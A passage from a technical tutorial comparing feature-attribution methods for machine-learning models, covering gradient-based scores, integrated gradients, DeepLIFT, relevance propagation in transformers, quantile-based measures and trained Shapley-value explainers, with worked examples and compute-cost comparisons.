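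These figures correspond to savings of 71% to 93%. How often the models disagree affects the cost more than the price of the cheaper model does. In the price example, explaining 200 sentences costs $12 with GPT-4o and about $0.31 with Qwen 2.5 7B, at the prices Liu and colleagues list. If the models disagree on 10% of inputs, the average cost is 0.9 × $0.31 + 0.1 × $12, or about $1.48. If the cheaper model were free, the average cost would still be $1.20.

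Liu and colleagues also used the borrowed explanations to delete examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its original performance. On chemistry questions, they could delete 41% of the examples, compared with 49% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 29% when deleting at random. On a set of maths problems, the figures were 36%, 37% and 25%.

These results don't show that both models rely on the same words. The check on each input compares only their answers, and two models can both classify a review as positive because of different words. The check on each task should detect this if it happens often, but it measures only the average, so individual explanations can still be wrong.

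The accuracy measure can also be too lenient. Suppose 85% of the masked inputs get the same answer as the original. An explanation that always predicts this answer is then 85% accurate without identifying any important words. If GPT-4o's own explanations are 90% accurate, the 90% rule accepts any explanation that is more than 81% accurate, so this one would pass.

An occasional wrong explanation does little harm when someone is shortening a prompt, because they can measure whether performance drops. Relying on a cheaper model's explanation is much riskier in an audit of, say, whether the expensive model used an applicant's gender, because the cheaper model may ignore gender when the expensive one doesn't. The auditor can test the suspected words by removing them and querying the expensive model. Also testing the explanation on 50 random masks would cost about $0.30 at the prices in the earlier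 example.

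## Using gradients instead of removals

Every removal requires another run of the model. With gradient access, one calculation gives the output's slope with respect to every feature, however many there are.

### One backward pass for all features

A network computes its output in small steps, called the forward pass. For the toy model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the first step multiplies x2 and x3 to get p = 1, and the second adds p to 2·x1 to get 3. The backward pass goes through these steps in reverse:

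1. The output changes by 2 per unit of x1 and by 1 per unit of p.
2. The product p changes by x3, which is 1, per unit of x2, and by x2, also 1, per unit of x3.
3. Multiplying the rates along each route from the output to an input gives the gradient, (2, 1, 1).

The rates for x2 and x3 both depend on the rate for p, which the backward pass computes only once. In a large network, the routes from different inputs to the output share nearly all their steps, so extra features add little work. A backward pass takes about one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole gradient takes about as much as two or three model calls.

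People with only query access could estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly and calling the model again, but this takes d + 1 calls, which removes the computational advantage of using gradients. It also doesn't work for text, because a word can't be changed slightly.

### Gradient times input

A large gradient doesn't mean that a feature contributed much, since the feature may already be at its baseline. The simplest correction multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

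φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the toy model, gradient times input gives 2, 1 and 1, the same scores as removing one feature at a time. The method estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero by assuming that the slope at the input stays constant. The estimate is exact if the output is linear in that feature, as it is here. For f = x² at x = 1, gradient times input gives 2, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 1.

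Language models convert each token into an embedding. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products to get one score per token. This implicitly compares each embedding with a baseline of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

A backward pass computes the gradient of one number, so explaining each token of a 100-token answer separately takes 100 passes. Explaining the log-probability of the whole answer takes only one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can accumulate over a model's generation steps.

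### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t·(x − x′) ) dt, for t from 0 to 1

In the toy model with a baseline of zero, the point at position t on the line is (t, t, t). The gradient there is (2, t, t). Averaging the gradient over t gives (2, 0.5, 0.5), which equals the Shapley values.

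The Owen method for sampling Shapley values makes every other feature present with probability t and averages over t. Integrated gradients instead sets every feature to a fraction t of its full change. In the product x2·x3, x2 adds 0.5 on average whether x3 is fully present half the time or half present all the time. The two methods therefore agree on this product, and on any sum of products in which no feature appears twice in the same product.

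Integrated gradients does not match the Shapley values for a typical neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs x1 + 2·x2 − 1 when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 2 at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), x1 alone gives 0 and x2 alone gives 1, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5. Integrated gradients follows the straight line of points (t, t) from the baseline to the input. The sum on that line is 3t − 1, so the neuron stays off until t reaches 1/3 and has a gradient of (1, 2) from then on. Integrated gradients therefore gives 2/3 and 4/3, which also add up to 2.

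The total is always right because adding up the slopes along any path gives the full change in the output. The path affects only how that change is divided among the features. A path that raises x2 to 1 before it starts to raise x3 would give x3 all the credit for their product, just as adding x2 before x3 does in permutation sampling. Shapley values average over all such stepwise paths, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal path.

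In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over a number of points, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey. If the scores don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), there are too few points. The table compares running times for a 4,000-token prompt, assuming one second per forward pass and two per backward pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
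| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 3 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| Leave-one-out | 4,001 | 0 | 67 minutes |
| KernelSHAP, ten coalitions per token | 40,000 | 0 | 11 hours |

GradientSHAP uses many baselines instead of one. For each sample, it draws a random background row and a random point on the line from that row to the input, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the row. The average of these products estimates the mean integrated gradients over the background data. Despite the name, these scores equal SHAP values only when integrated gradients equal Shapley values for each baseline.

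### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline and records how much each neuron changes between the two. In the backward pass, its standard rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear neuron with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input.

For the neuron above, the sum rises from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. Multiplying by the weights 1 and 2 gives scores of 2/3 and 4/3, the same as integrated gradients, with only two forward passes and one backward pass. The two methods agree for any single neuron because the ratio is the average slope along the straight line. In deeper networks they can differ. Sarpong and Commey describe conditions under which they converge, but these exclude networks with attention or skip connections, both of which large language models have.

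DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in their SHAP paper, averages DeepLIFT scores over many background rows. With 100 rows, it takes about 100 backward passes per explanation, however many features there are. Sarpong and Commey write that it gives exact Shapley values for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. The neuron above is a counterexample, since it is a linear step followed by a ReLU and DeepSHAP does not give its Shapley values of 0.5 and 1.5. DeepSHAP is better understood as a fast approximation whose error is unknown unless someone checks it.

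### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes back the output itself. It starts with the model's output as the total "relevance" and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each input contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ ) · Rⱼ

zᵢ·wᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, and zⱼ is the total input to neuron j. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In the toy model, the output of 3 is the sum of 2 from x1 and 1 from the product, so x1 gets a relevance of 2 and the product gets 1. If the product's relevance is split equally, x2 and x3 get 0.5 each.

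Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain many products. In an attention layer, each token's new representation is a weighted average of "value" vectors from the tokens it attends to. The weights and the values both depend on the tokens, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between them. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. *AttnLRP* (2024) introduced a method of the same name that assigns half to each. It then uses gradient times input to pass the weights' half back through the softmax, the step that makes the weights add up to 1.

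Under equal splitting, the scores can depend on the order in which a program multiplies its inputs, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If a program computes (2·3)·4, the 4 gets half of the 24, and the other two numbers get 6 each. If it computes 2·(3·4), the 2 gets 12 instead. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give 8 to each number. The researchers also trained small attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits, and computing the same products in a different order changed the scores there too.

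Arras and colleagues found a simple way to compute AttnLRP by rewriting a few steps of the network so that its gradients change but its outputs stay the same. For a product a·b, the software treats half of the product as a constant. This halves the gradient, and multiplying it by the input then gives exactly the equal split. One forward and one backward pass therefore produce all the scores. The method was 1.8 to 2 times faster than the original AttnLRP software on BERT, an older language model, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times faster on Llama 3.2 1B.

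Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because a backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. The listed memory use of LXT, the original AttnLRP software, grows with the square root of the number of layers. This is possible because the software keeps the results of only some layers and recomputes the rest.

Researchers are still revising the rules. *Revisiting LRP* points out that they leave out positional encoding, the information about each token's position in the text, and so lose some relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the individual operations recorded during the forward pass, which reduces the need for new code for each architecture. Its title includes "model-agnostic", but the method still needs access to the model's internals.

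### How accurate the scores are on language models

Arras and colleagues tested these methods on a grammar task. The model reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, a prediction that should depend on the verb's subject. They built a dataset of 29,000 examples and checked whether each method ranked the subject among the two most important tokens. ALTI-Logit, a related method, follows contributions through the attention layers and needs two forward passes.

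| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

Gradient times input was slightly worse than random scores on GPT-2 small and not much better on Llama. AttnLRP takes the same number of passes and found the subject more than twice as often on all three models. An analyst who can modify the model's code therefore has little reason to use plain gradient times input on a language model.

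The best method differed between models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In larger versions of GPT-2 and Llama, the best method for each stayed the same, so the difference probably isn't chance. The task is also narrow, and a method that finds the subject of a verb may still do badly when the evidence is spread over several paragraphs.

You et al. used leave-one-out scores as the standard and got a different ranking. For BERT models that classify film reviews, CP-LRP's relevance scores matched the leave-one-out scores better than AttnLRP's did. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the softmax rule partly explains the difference. When a layer attends equally to every token, the weights reflect a default rather than evidence about the input, but AttnLRP still passes relevance back through them. AttnLRP had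 done better on earlier tests that delete or insert tokens in order of importance. Leave-one-out also gives low scores to repeated information, so matching it closely isn't always an advantage.

Using gradients saves the most time on long prompts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to find out why small Qwen3 models failed at standard benchmarks. In one benchmark, where the model acts as an agent, prompts average 12,374 tokens. At one second per call, leave-one-out would take about three and a half hours on a prompt of that length.

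For each failure, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, then explained the difference between the model's scores for the two. In one case, the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma although the instructions prohibited them. The word "commas" in the prompt hardly counted against the comma in that model, but it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter version.

The scores for input tokens revealed a likely cause in most of the instruction-following, agent and coding failures examined. Masking about two of the top-ranked tokens was enough, on average, to make the model stop preferring the wrong token, so these tokens did influence the output. But many maths failures remained unexplained. For example, when a model gets a digit of 1.0175 to the power of 20 wrong, the error comes from the arithmetic rather than from any word in the prompt.

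The approach also applies only to failures where replacing a single wrong token corrects the answer. Only about 200 of the 926 failures qualified, and people then judged by eye whether the scores explained them. The results show that AttnLRP can help debug some failures, but not how often it would explain failures in general.

### Flat regions, noise and baselines

Gradient times input fails when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output is 0.993 and falls to 0 if x is removed, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so gradient times input gives only 0.034. Integrated gradients gives 0.993 because it also covers the steep part of the curve, and DeepLIFT gives the same value. This problem is common in classifiers, because a confident prediction barely changes when any one feature changes slightly. Explaining the model's score before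 it becomes a probability avoids one source of flatness, but neurons inside the network can level off too.

The gradient in a deep network can also be noisy, changing abruptly between nearly identical inputs, and this gets worse with depth. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. With 50 noisy copies it needs 50 backward passes, and the analyst must decide how much noise to add. The scores stay erratic if there is too little, and reflect the model's average behaviour over a wide area around the input if there is too much. Arras and colleagues left SmoothGrad and integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because an analyst who doesn't know the right answer can't tune such settings.

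Like Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT depend on the baseline. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any feature that equals its baseline. With a black baseline, the black pixels of an image therefore always score zero, even if the model uses them to recognise a black cat. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching the baseline from zero to the average input reversed the sign of most features' scores.

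The points between the baseline and the input can also cause problems. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which the model can probably handle, but the midpoint between a zero embedding and a word's embedding is a vector the model never saw in training. Averaging over real background rows makes the baseline realistic but not the points in between.

### A global measure from gradients

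Averaging local scores over a dataset gives a global measure. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for time-series forecasting models by averaging the absolute value of each input's relevance, which keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling.

Zhou and Li average gradients with weights that depend on the outcome. Their question concerns a whole population: if everyone's value of feature j rose slightly, how much would a given quantile of the outcome change? A policymaker might ask, for example, whether more training would raise the 10th percentile of income, which a feature's effect on average income doesn't show. Their measure is

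βⱼ(τ) = (1/n) Σ [ f_R(q − h(Xᵢ)) / f_Y(q) ] · ∂h(Xᵢ)/∂xⱼ

Here q is the quantile at level τ, so q is the 10th percentile when τ = 0.1. The trained model is h, its error on a row is R = Y − h(X), and f_R and f_Y are the densities of the errors and the outcomes.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose feature j rises by a small amount s in every row. The prediction for row i then rises by s times its gradient. This moves the outcome across q only if it was already very close to q, and f_R(q − h(Xᵢ)) measures how likely that is. Averaging over rows gives the extra share of the population above q. The quantile then moves up until the original share is below it again, and how far it moves depends on f_Y(q), the density of outcomes at q.

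The fraction in brackets therefore gives more weight to rows whose outcomes are likely to be near the quantile. Suppose half the population has predicted outcomes near 10 and the other half near 20, with small errors. If one unit of a feature adds 1 to the outcome in the first group and 3 in the second, the feature's score is 1 at the 25th percentile and 3 at the 75th.

The density of the errors is hard to estimate for rows far from the quantile. In a linear example, at least 45% of the rows required estimating the density at an error larger than any in the data, and the share was higher away from the median. To make these estimates, Zhou and Li assume that large errors become rarer according to a power law. If the errors are normally distributed, large ones become rarer faster than that, so distant rows may get too much weight.

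### Pruning weak features without refitting

Estimated gradients are rarely exactly zero, so Zhou and Li add a test that removes weak features:

1. Use the model's predictions and errors to reconstruct the quantile, and compare it with the quantile in the data. If they differ significantly, skip the pruning, because the model doesn't fit well enough.
2. Take the feature with the weakest score, set its column to zero in every row and run the same model again.
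3. Reconstruct the quantile from the new predictions. If it still doesn't differ significantly from the real one, mark the feature as irrelevant, leave its column at zero and go on to the next weakest.
4. Stop at the first feature whose removal makes a significant difference.

According to the published algorithm, a feature's scores become zero only if the feature fails the test at every quantile considered. Each test takes one model call per row. With 500 features and 1,000 rows, the tests take at most 500,000 calls per quantile, compared with 5 million for permutation importance with ten shuffles. Computing the gradients takes 1,000 backward passes.

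The test can discard useful features, because failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. With few rows, even a fairly important feature may not change the quantile significantly. Setting a column to zero also makes sense only if zero is a typical value, as it was in the simulations.

### What the simulations found

Zhou and Li simulated 1,000 rows with either 4 or 500 features and repeated each simulation 500 times. The true coefficient of X2 was always −5, so its score should be −5 at all quantiles. With four features, they used generalised additive models, which add up a smooth curve for each feature and, where needed, a joint surface for two features. With 500 features, they used a penalised regression on 1,500 polynomial terms. They did not test neural networks or tree ensembles, and although the abstract mentions real data examples, the paper reports only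 simulations.

With four features and normal errors, one of the simulated outcomes was

Y = (1 + 2·X1)² − 5·X2 + error

The average score of X2 was between −4.83 and −5.31 across five quantiles, and the two irrelevant features scored zero. The results were less stable with Cauchy errors, which are sometimes so extreme that their distribution has no average.

The scores for X1 are more of a problem. The gradient with respect to X1 is 4 + 8·X1, so X1 should matter more at some quantiles than at others. For this outcome, the formula gives a score of about 3 at the 10th percentile and 6 at the 90th. The published averages are 4.37 and 4.20, and at all five quantiles they are 0.87 times the size of the score for X2. Averaging the gradients and the weights separately before multiplying them would produce this pattern, because it removes the differences between quantiles that the method is supposed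 to measure.

With 500 features, the scores of X1 do vary, but in the wrong direction, falling from 5.80 at the 10th percentile to 3.24 at the 90th. At the 10th percentile, X2 had an average score of −0.03 instead of −5, so the pruning must have removed it in nearly every run. Its score was about −5 at the other four quantiles, so the published rule should have kept it here too.

Excluding the runs with Cauchy errors, the pruning set under 1% of the irrelevant features to zero in two of the three 500-feature simulations and about 6% to 7% in the third. These low rates don't necessarily mean the pruning failed, because the penalised regression had probably already given most irrelevant features a score of zero. Zhou and Li don't report how many non-zero scores remained.

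The simulations therefore support using the method to recover a constant effect when there are few features and the model fits well, but they don't show that it can identify where in the distribution a feature matters. Anyone who wants to use it for that should first test it on simulated data with a known answer.

### When the quantile measure is useful

Zhou and Li's measure requires a trained model and outcomes for a representative dataset. The model must be differentiable and accurate, with errors that don't depend on the features. The relation between features and outcome must also stay the same after the shift. If everyone got another year of education, for example, employers might pay less for each year, and a model trained on today's wages would overstate the gain.

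Unlike Shapley values, the scores are rates of change per unit of a feature, and they don't add up to any particular total. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars therefore multiplies its score by 1,000. A feature can also determine the outcome completely and still score zero. If Y = X1² and X1 is distributed symmetrically around zero, a small shift in X1 raises the outcome for half the population and lowers it for the other half, leaving every quantile almost unchanged. Permutation importance would give X1 a high score, because shuffling it would make the predictions much less accurate.

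## Training a small add-on while the model stays frozen

An analyst can also train a few added parameters while the model's own parameters stay frozen. With gradient access, the analyst can train a weight on each input and use the size of that weight as the importance score. With only query access, the analyst can train a second network to predict the scores for any input. Nearly all the computation in both cases goes into training, so the add-on saves computation only if training it takes less than the input removals it replaces.

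### One trainable weight per feature

Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, insert a layer between the input and a trained network. The layer multiplies each feature by its own weight:

x′ᵢ = max(0, wᵢ) · xᵢ

Training then works like this:

1. Set every weight to 1, so that the network at first receives its usual inputs.
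2. Run the data through the layer and the frozen network, and compute the prediction loss plus an L1 penalty, λ Σ |wᵢ|.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights only, and adjust them.
4. Repeat over several passes through the data, then rank the features by their final weights.

As in the LASSO, the penalty pushes the weights of unneeded features to zero. When training starts, the derivative of the output with respect to weight i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, or gradient times input. Training then corrects this initial estimate as the weights change.

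The number of forward and backward passes needed to train the add-on doesn't depend on the number of features. One of the test datasets records the activity of 54,676 genes in 151 breast tissue samples. Training for 100 epochs on this dataset would take 15,100 forward and backward passes, while permutation importance with ten shuffles per gene would take about 83 million model calls.

On an artificial dataset with 50 features, the post-hoc layer found the two informative ones in every run. All the other methods compared, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and removing one feature at a time, did too, so this test was too easy to separate them. On a harder dataset with 30 informative features among 100, an average of 90.6% of the layer's top 30 features were informative, compared with 96% to 99% for the other post-hoc methods. The original version of the layer, which trains with the network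 from the start, found all 30. The post-hoc layer's selection also varied more with the training data. Two runs shared roughly 26 of their top 30 features, compared with 28 to 30 for the other post-hoc methods. When Suwa and colleagues used TabPFN as the frozen model, the layer and KernelSHAP both scored 0.966, or 29 of the 30 features.

The results on gene data are harder to judge because nobody knows which genes should rank highest. On the liver data, which has 22,284 genes and only 48 samples, the layer's top 100 was more stable than any other method's. Two runs shared about 64 genes, compared with 22 to 42 for the other post-hoc methods. On the breast data, which has six classes, the layer was less stable on every measure. Suwa and colleagues suggest that one weight per feature can't represent a gene that matters for only some of the classes.

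Adding the layer also raised accuracy on the breast data from 94.5% to 97.0%, but each test set had only about 15 samples, so the gain is less than one sample per test set. A real improvement would also have a drawback, because the combined model would no longer behave like the frozen one. If the network has learned to respond to an irrelevant gene, setting that gene's weight to zero lowers the loss, so the gene scores zero even though the frozen model still responds to it. The weights therefore suit a scientist looking for useful genes better than an auditor checking what the model responds to.

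### Shrinking a feature is not removing it

A weight of zero replaces a feature's value with zero. Unless the analyst has rescaled every column to have a mean of zero, this can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a patient with a blood pressure of zero.

Multiplying a feature by a weight between zero and one rescales it without removing information. If every patient's blood pressure is halved, different readings remain different, so the column is as informative as before. Retraining could compensate by doubling the network's response to the column, but a frozen network can't adjust, and it may receive values that were absent from its training data. The loss therefore depends on how the network responds to a change of scale, as well as on how much it relies on the feature.

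In an extreme case, a network might only check whether a value is positive. Multiplying that value by 0.01 changes none of the predictions, so the penalty pushes the weight almost to zero, even if this check decides every output.

The weights are also a poor guide to how much more one feature matters than another. Suppose the model is a weighted sum of independent features with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, its predictions are correct, and the loss is squared error. For a feature with coefficient c, the best weight is

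w = 1 − λ / (2c²), or 0 if this is negative.

With λ = 0.5, coefficients of 10, 1 and 0.5 give weights of 0.9975, 0.75 and 0. The weights rank the features correctly, but the first feature's weight is only a third larger than the second's, even though the first accounts for 100 times as much variation.

If two columns are identical and have the same coefficient, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of 1 and 0 then give the same loss and penalty as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. This may be one reason rankings vary between runs on gene data, where many genes rise and fall together.

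### Masks for a single input

A global weight can't show that different rows depend on different features. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, give an example with two groups of patients:

y = −2·x1 + x2 − 0.5·x3 in group 1

y = −0.5·x3 + x4 − 2·x5 in group 2

A global ranking has to keep all five features, although each patient's outcome depends on three.

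The local version learns a separate set of weights, called a mask, for each input. With the model frozen, the analyst looks for the mask m that minimises

[ f(x) − f(m·x + (1 − m)·b) ]² + λ Σ mᵢ

where b is a baseline and each mᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the output close to the original, and the second favours masks that keep few features. Unlike the feature selection layer, this formula lets the analyst choose a baseline other than zero.

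For the toy model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero and binary masks, keeping all three features gives a loss of 3λ. Keeping only x1 gives a loss of 1 + λ, because the output falls from 3 to 2. The best mask therefore keeps everything when λ is 0.2 and only x1 when λ is 0.6. It never keeps x2 without x3, whatever the penalty. Such a mask identifies a set of features that can reproduce the output, but it doesn't divide the credit among them.

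Finding a mask requires a separate optimisation for each input. If it takes 300 steps and each step uses as much compute as three model calls, one mask takes about as much compute as 900 calls, regardless of the number of features. Training one network to produce masks for all inputs spreads this compute across them, and Yang and colleagues cite several methods that do so for trained models.

Their own method trains the mask network and the predictor together, so it can't explain an existing model, but its solution to the problem of half-removed features is useful more generally. The mask network outputs a number μ for each feature, and the weight is

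z = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ + noise))

Random noise changes a weight near 0.5 from one step to the next, which disturbs the predictions. If μ is far from zero, the weight stays at 0 or 1 despite the noise. Training therefore drives most weights to 0 or 1, so those features are either replaced by zero or kept. The penalty is the expected number of features with a non-zero weight, which, unlike a simple count, has a usable gradient.

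### FastSHAP: learning Shapley values without seeing any

A network can also learn to predict Shapley values directly. The obvious way to train it is to compute exact values for thousands of inputs and use them as labels, but this would require the very computation that the analyst wants to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid labels by using the regression behind KernelSHAP. The explainer network takes an input x and returns d scores, φ₁(x) to φ_d(x). Its loss is the average of

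[ v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]², summed over the features i in S

over random inputs x and random coalitions S. Coalitions come up in proportion to their KernelSHAP weights, and v is the value function for the input x.

KernelSHAP solves this regression separately for each input. FastSHAP instead trains one network on batches of inputs and coalitions. The exact Shapley values minimise the loss for each input, so a sufficiently flexible network with enough data would learn to output them.

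The right scores can't be determined from any single coalition, and even the exact scores rarely bring the loss to zero. Training only has to find the scores with the lowest average squared error across coalitions. In the toy model, that average over the six middle coalitions is 0.17 for the exact scores, (2, 0.5, 0.5), and 0.33 for (2, 1, 0).

The scores must also add up to v(all) − v(none). FastSHAP can enforce this by subtracting the sum of the predicted scores from that total and adding an equal share of the difference to each score. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step always brings the scores closer to the exact values.

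By default, FastSHAP first trains a separate surrogate network that predicts the model's output from an input with some features masked. The surrogate approximates conditional replacement and gives v(S) in one call, rather than one call per background row. Any error in the surrogate carries over to the scores. Analysts can skip the surrogate and use marginal replacement or a fixed baseline.

On tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model calls per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and permutation sampling with reversed orders needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP saved much more time on images, which Jethani and colleagues divided into 196 patches. It explained 1,000 images in 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 7.6 hours on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and 18 hours on Imagenette, a set of photographs. However, training FastSHAP took 11.6 hours for CIFAR-10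 and 2.4 hours for Imagenette.

### Training on cheap, noisy labels

Labels turn out to be affordable after all, because they don't need to be accurate. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, train the explainer on rough sampled estimates, one per input. ("Amortization" means spreading a one-time cost over many uses.)

In the toy model, a single random order gives x2 a score of 0 or 1. A network trained with squared error on many such labels will predict their average, which is the exact Shapley value of 0.5. In practice each input gets only one noisy label, but similar inputs usually have similar Shapley values, so the network averages out the noise across them.

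This works only if the labels are unbiased. In that case, for a label y and exact scores φ,

average of ‖prediction − y‖² = average of ‖prediction − φ‖² + the variance of the labels

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the left side also minimises the real error. Noise slows training but doesn't change the answer the network is learning. If the labels are consistently wrong in one direction, the network learns the wrong answer, and more data won't help. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator whose labels led to poor explanations. KernelSHAP is slightly biased in small samples but worked well.

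The test used Imagenette, again with 196 patches per image. The noisiest labels used 512 KernelSHAP samples, and the network's predictions were much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Its error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, depending on the quality of the labels. That is about ten times as many samples as the labels used.

Training the network took little computation compared with making the labels. Covert and colleagues compared two uses of the same total computation on a fixed set of images, either 2,440 samples per image without a network or 2,257 samples per image plus training. The network had lower error with as few as 250 images, and its advantage grew with more. An analyst who has already computed sampled explanations for a whole dataset can therefore improve them with little extra computation. Covert and colleagues also found that stochastic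 amortization and FastSHAP were about equally accurate when given equal computation.

### How large the errors are

Extra model calls improve a sampled estimate but don't reduce a trained explainer's error. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) compared both with near-exact Shapley values on ten tabular datasets. The table shows four of them. Errors are the distances between the estimated and reference scores, so lower is better.

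| Dataset | Features | Permutation sampling | FastSHAP | LightningSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 10 | 0.007 | 0.185 | 0.167 |
| Click | 11 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Census | 12 | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.048 |
| Jannis | 55 | 0.012 | 0.178 | 0.145 |

Across all ten datasets, FastSHAP's error was roughly 15 to 60 times that of permutation sampling. This is consistent with the earlier finding that FastSHAP matches the accuracy of sampling with a few hundred to 2,000 calls, and it shows how much accuracy an analyst loses by not sampling further.

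Average errors also hide bad individual explanations. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a model classified as negative. The reference explanation attributes the classification to the words "not amazing", but the trained explainer misses them.

The proposed remedy is to identify the inputs on which the explainer is likely to fail. One way is to train 20 explainers from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Another is to train a small network to predict the explainer's error, which takes less computation. The table shows the explainer's mean squared error on all inputs and on the half that these checks rated most reliable.

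| Task | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Income (12 features) | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| News popularity (58 features) | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

For the doubtful inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute a sampled explanation and average it with the predicted one, using weights chosen on separate data. This weighted average was more accurate than the predicted explanation alone, even when the sampled explanation was less accurate than the predicted one.

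### Reducing the training cost

LightningSHAP trains one network instead of FastSHAP's two. FastSHAP's surrogate predicts the output for a masked input, and its explainer predicts scores that should add up to that output. Since the sum of the scores is a prediction of the output, a single network can make both predictions. This cut training time by 25% to 61% on eight of the ten tabular datasets, by 30% on CIFAR-10 and by 54% on Imagenette, but training took longer on the two smallest tabular datasets. LightningSHAP also had a lower error than FastSHAP on all ten tabular datasets.

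Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use an additive model in place of a general network. It contains a separate function for each feature and for selected small groups of features, and it predicts

v(S) ≈ Σ φ_T(x_T), summed over the groups T that lie entirely inside S

Here φ_T depends only on the features in T, while each FastSHAP score may depend on the whole input. As in PolySHAP, the members of each group then share its contribution equally:

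φᵢ = Σ φ_T(x_T) / |T|, summed over the groups T that contain i

For the toy model with a baseline of zero, the functions are 2·x1 for the first feature and x2·x3 for the pair. The scores for any input are therefore 2·x1, x2·x3/2 and x2·x3/2.

Training on random coalitions makes these functions reliable. An ordinary additive model could put the 2·x1 term into a function of x1 and x2 together, which would give x2 half the credit. InstaSHAP's training includes some coalitions that contain x1 without x2, where only the function of x1 alone can account for the output.

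InstaSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP on synthetic data with ten features. On real data, its usefulness depends on whether an additive model can match the black box. For hourly bike rentals, a neural network left 6.6% of the variation unexplained, an additive model with single-feature functions left 17.4%, and one that also used functions of small feature groups left 6.2%. An analyst could replace the network with this last model and wouldn't need a post-hoc explanation. For photographs of 200 bird species, a standard network was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 33.2% for an additive model of single patches and 46.8% for one with groups of up to nine neighbouring patches. Enouen and Liu conclude that Shapley values leave out much of how the bird network works. The additive models are also too inaccurate to replace it.

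### When training pays off

Suppose training takes T model calls, and a sampled explanation takes m. Explaining N inputs costs N·m calls with sampling and about T + N calls with a trained explainer, which needs roughly one call per input. The two are equal when N = T/(m − 1), or approximately

N = T/m

For example, training on 10,000 inputs with 32 coalitions each, repeated for 50 passes through the data, takes T = 16 million calls. The number of explanations needed to recover this cost depends on how efficient the alternative is:

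| Calls per sampled explanation (m) | Break-even (T/m) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 32,000 |
| 200 | 80,000 |

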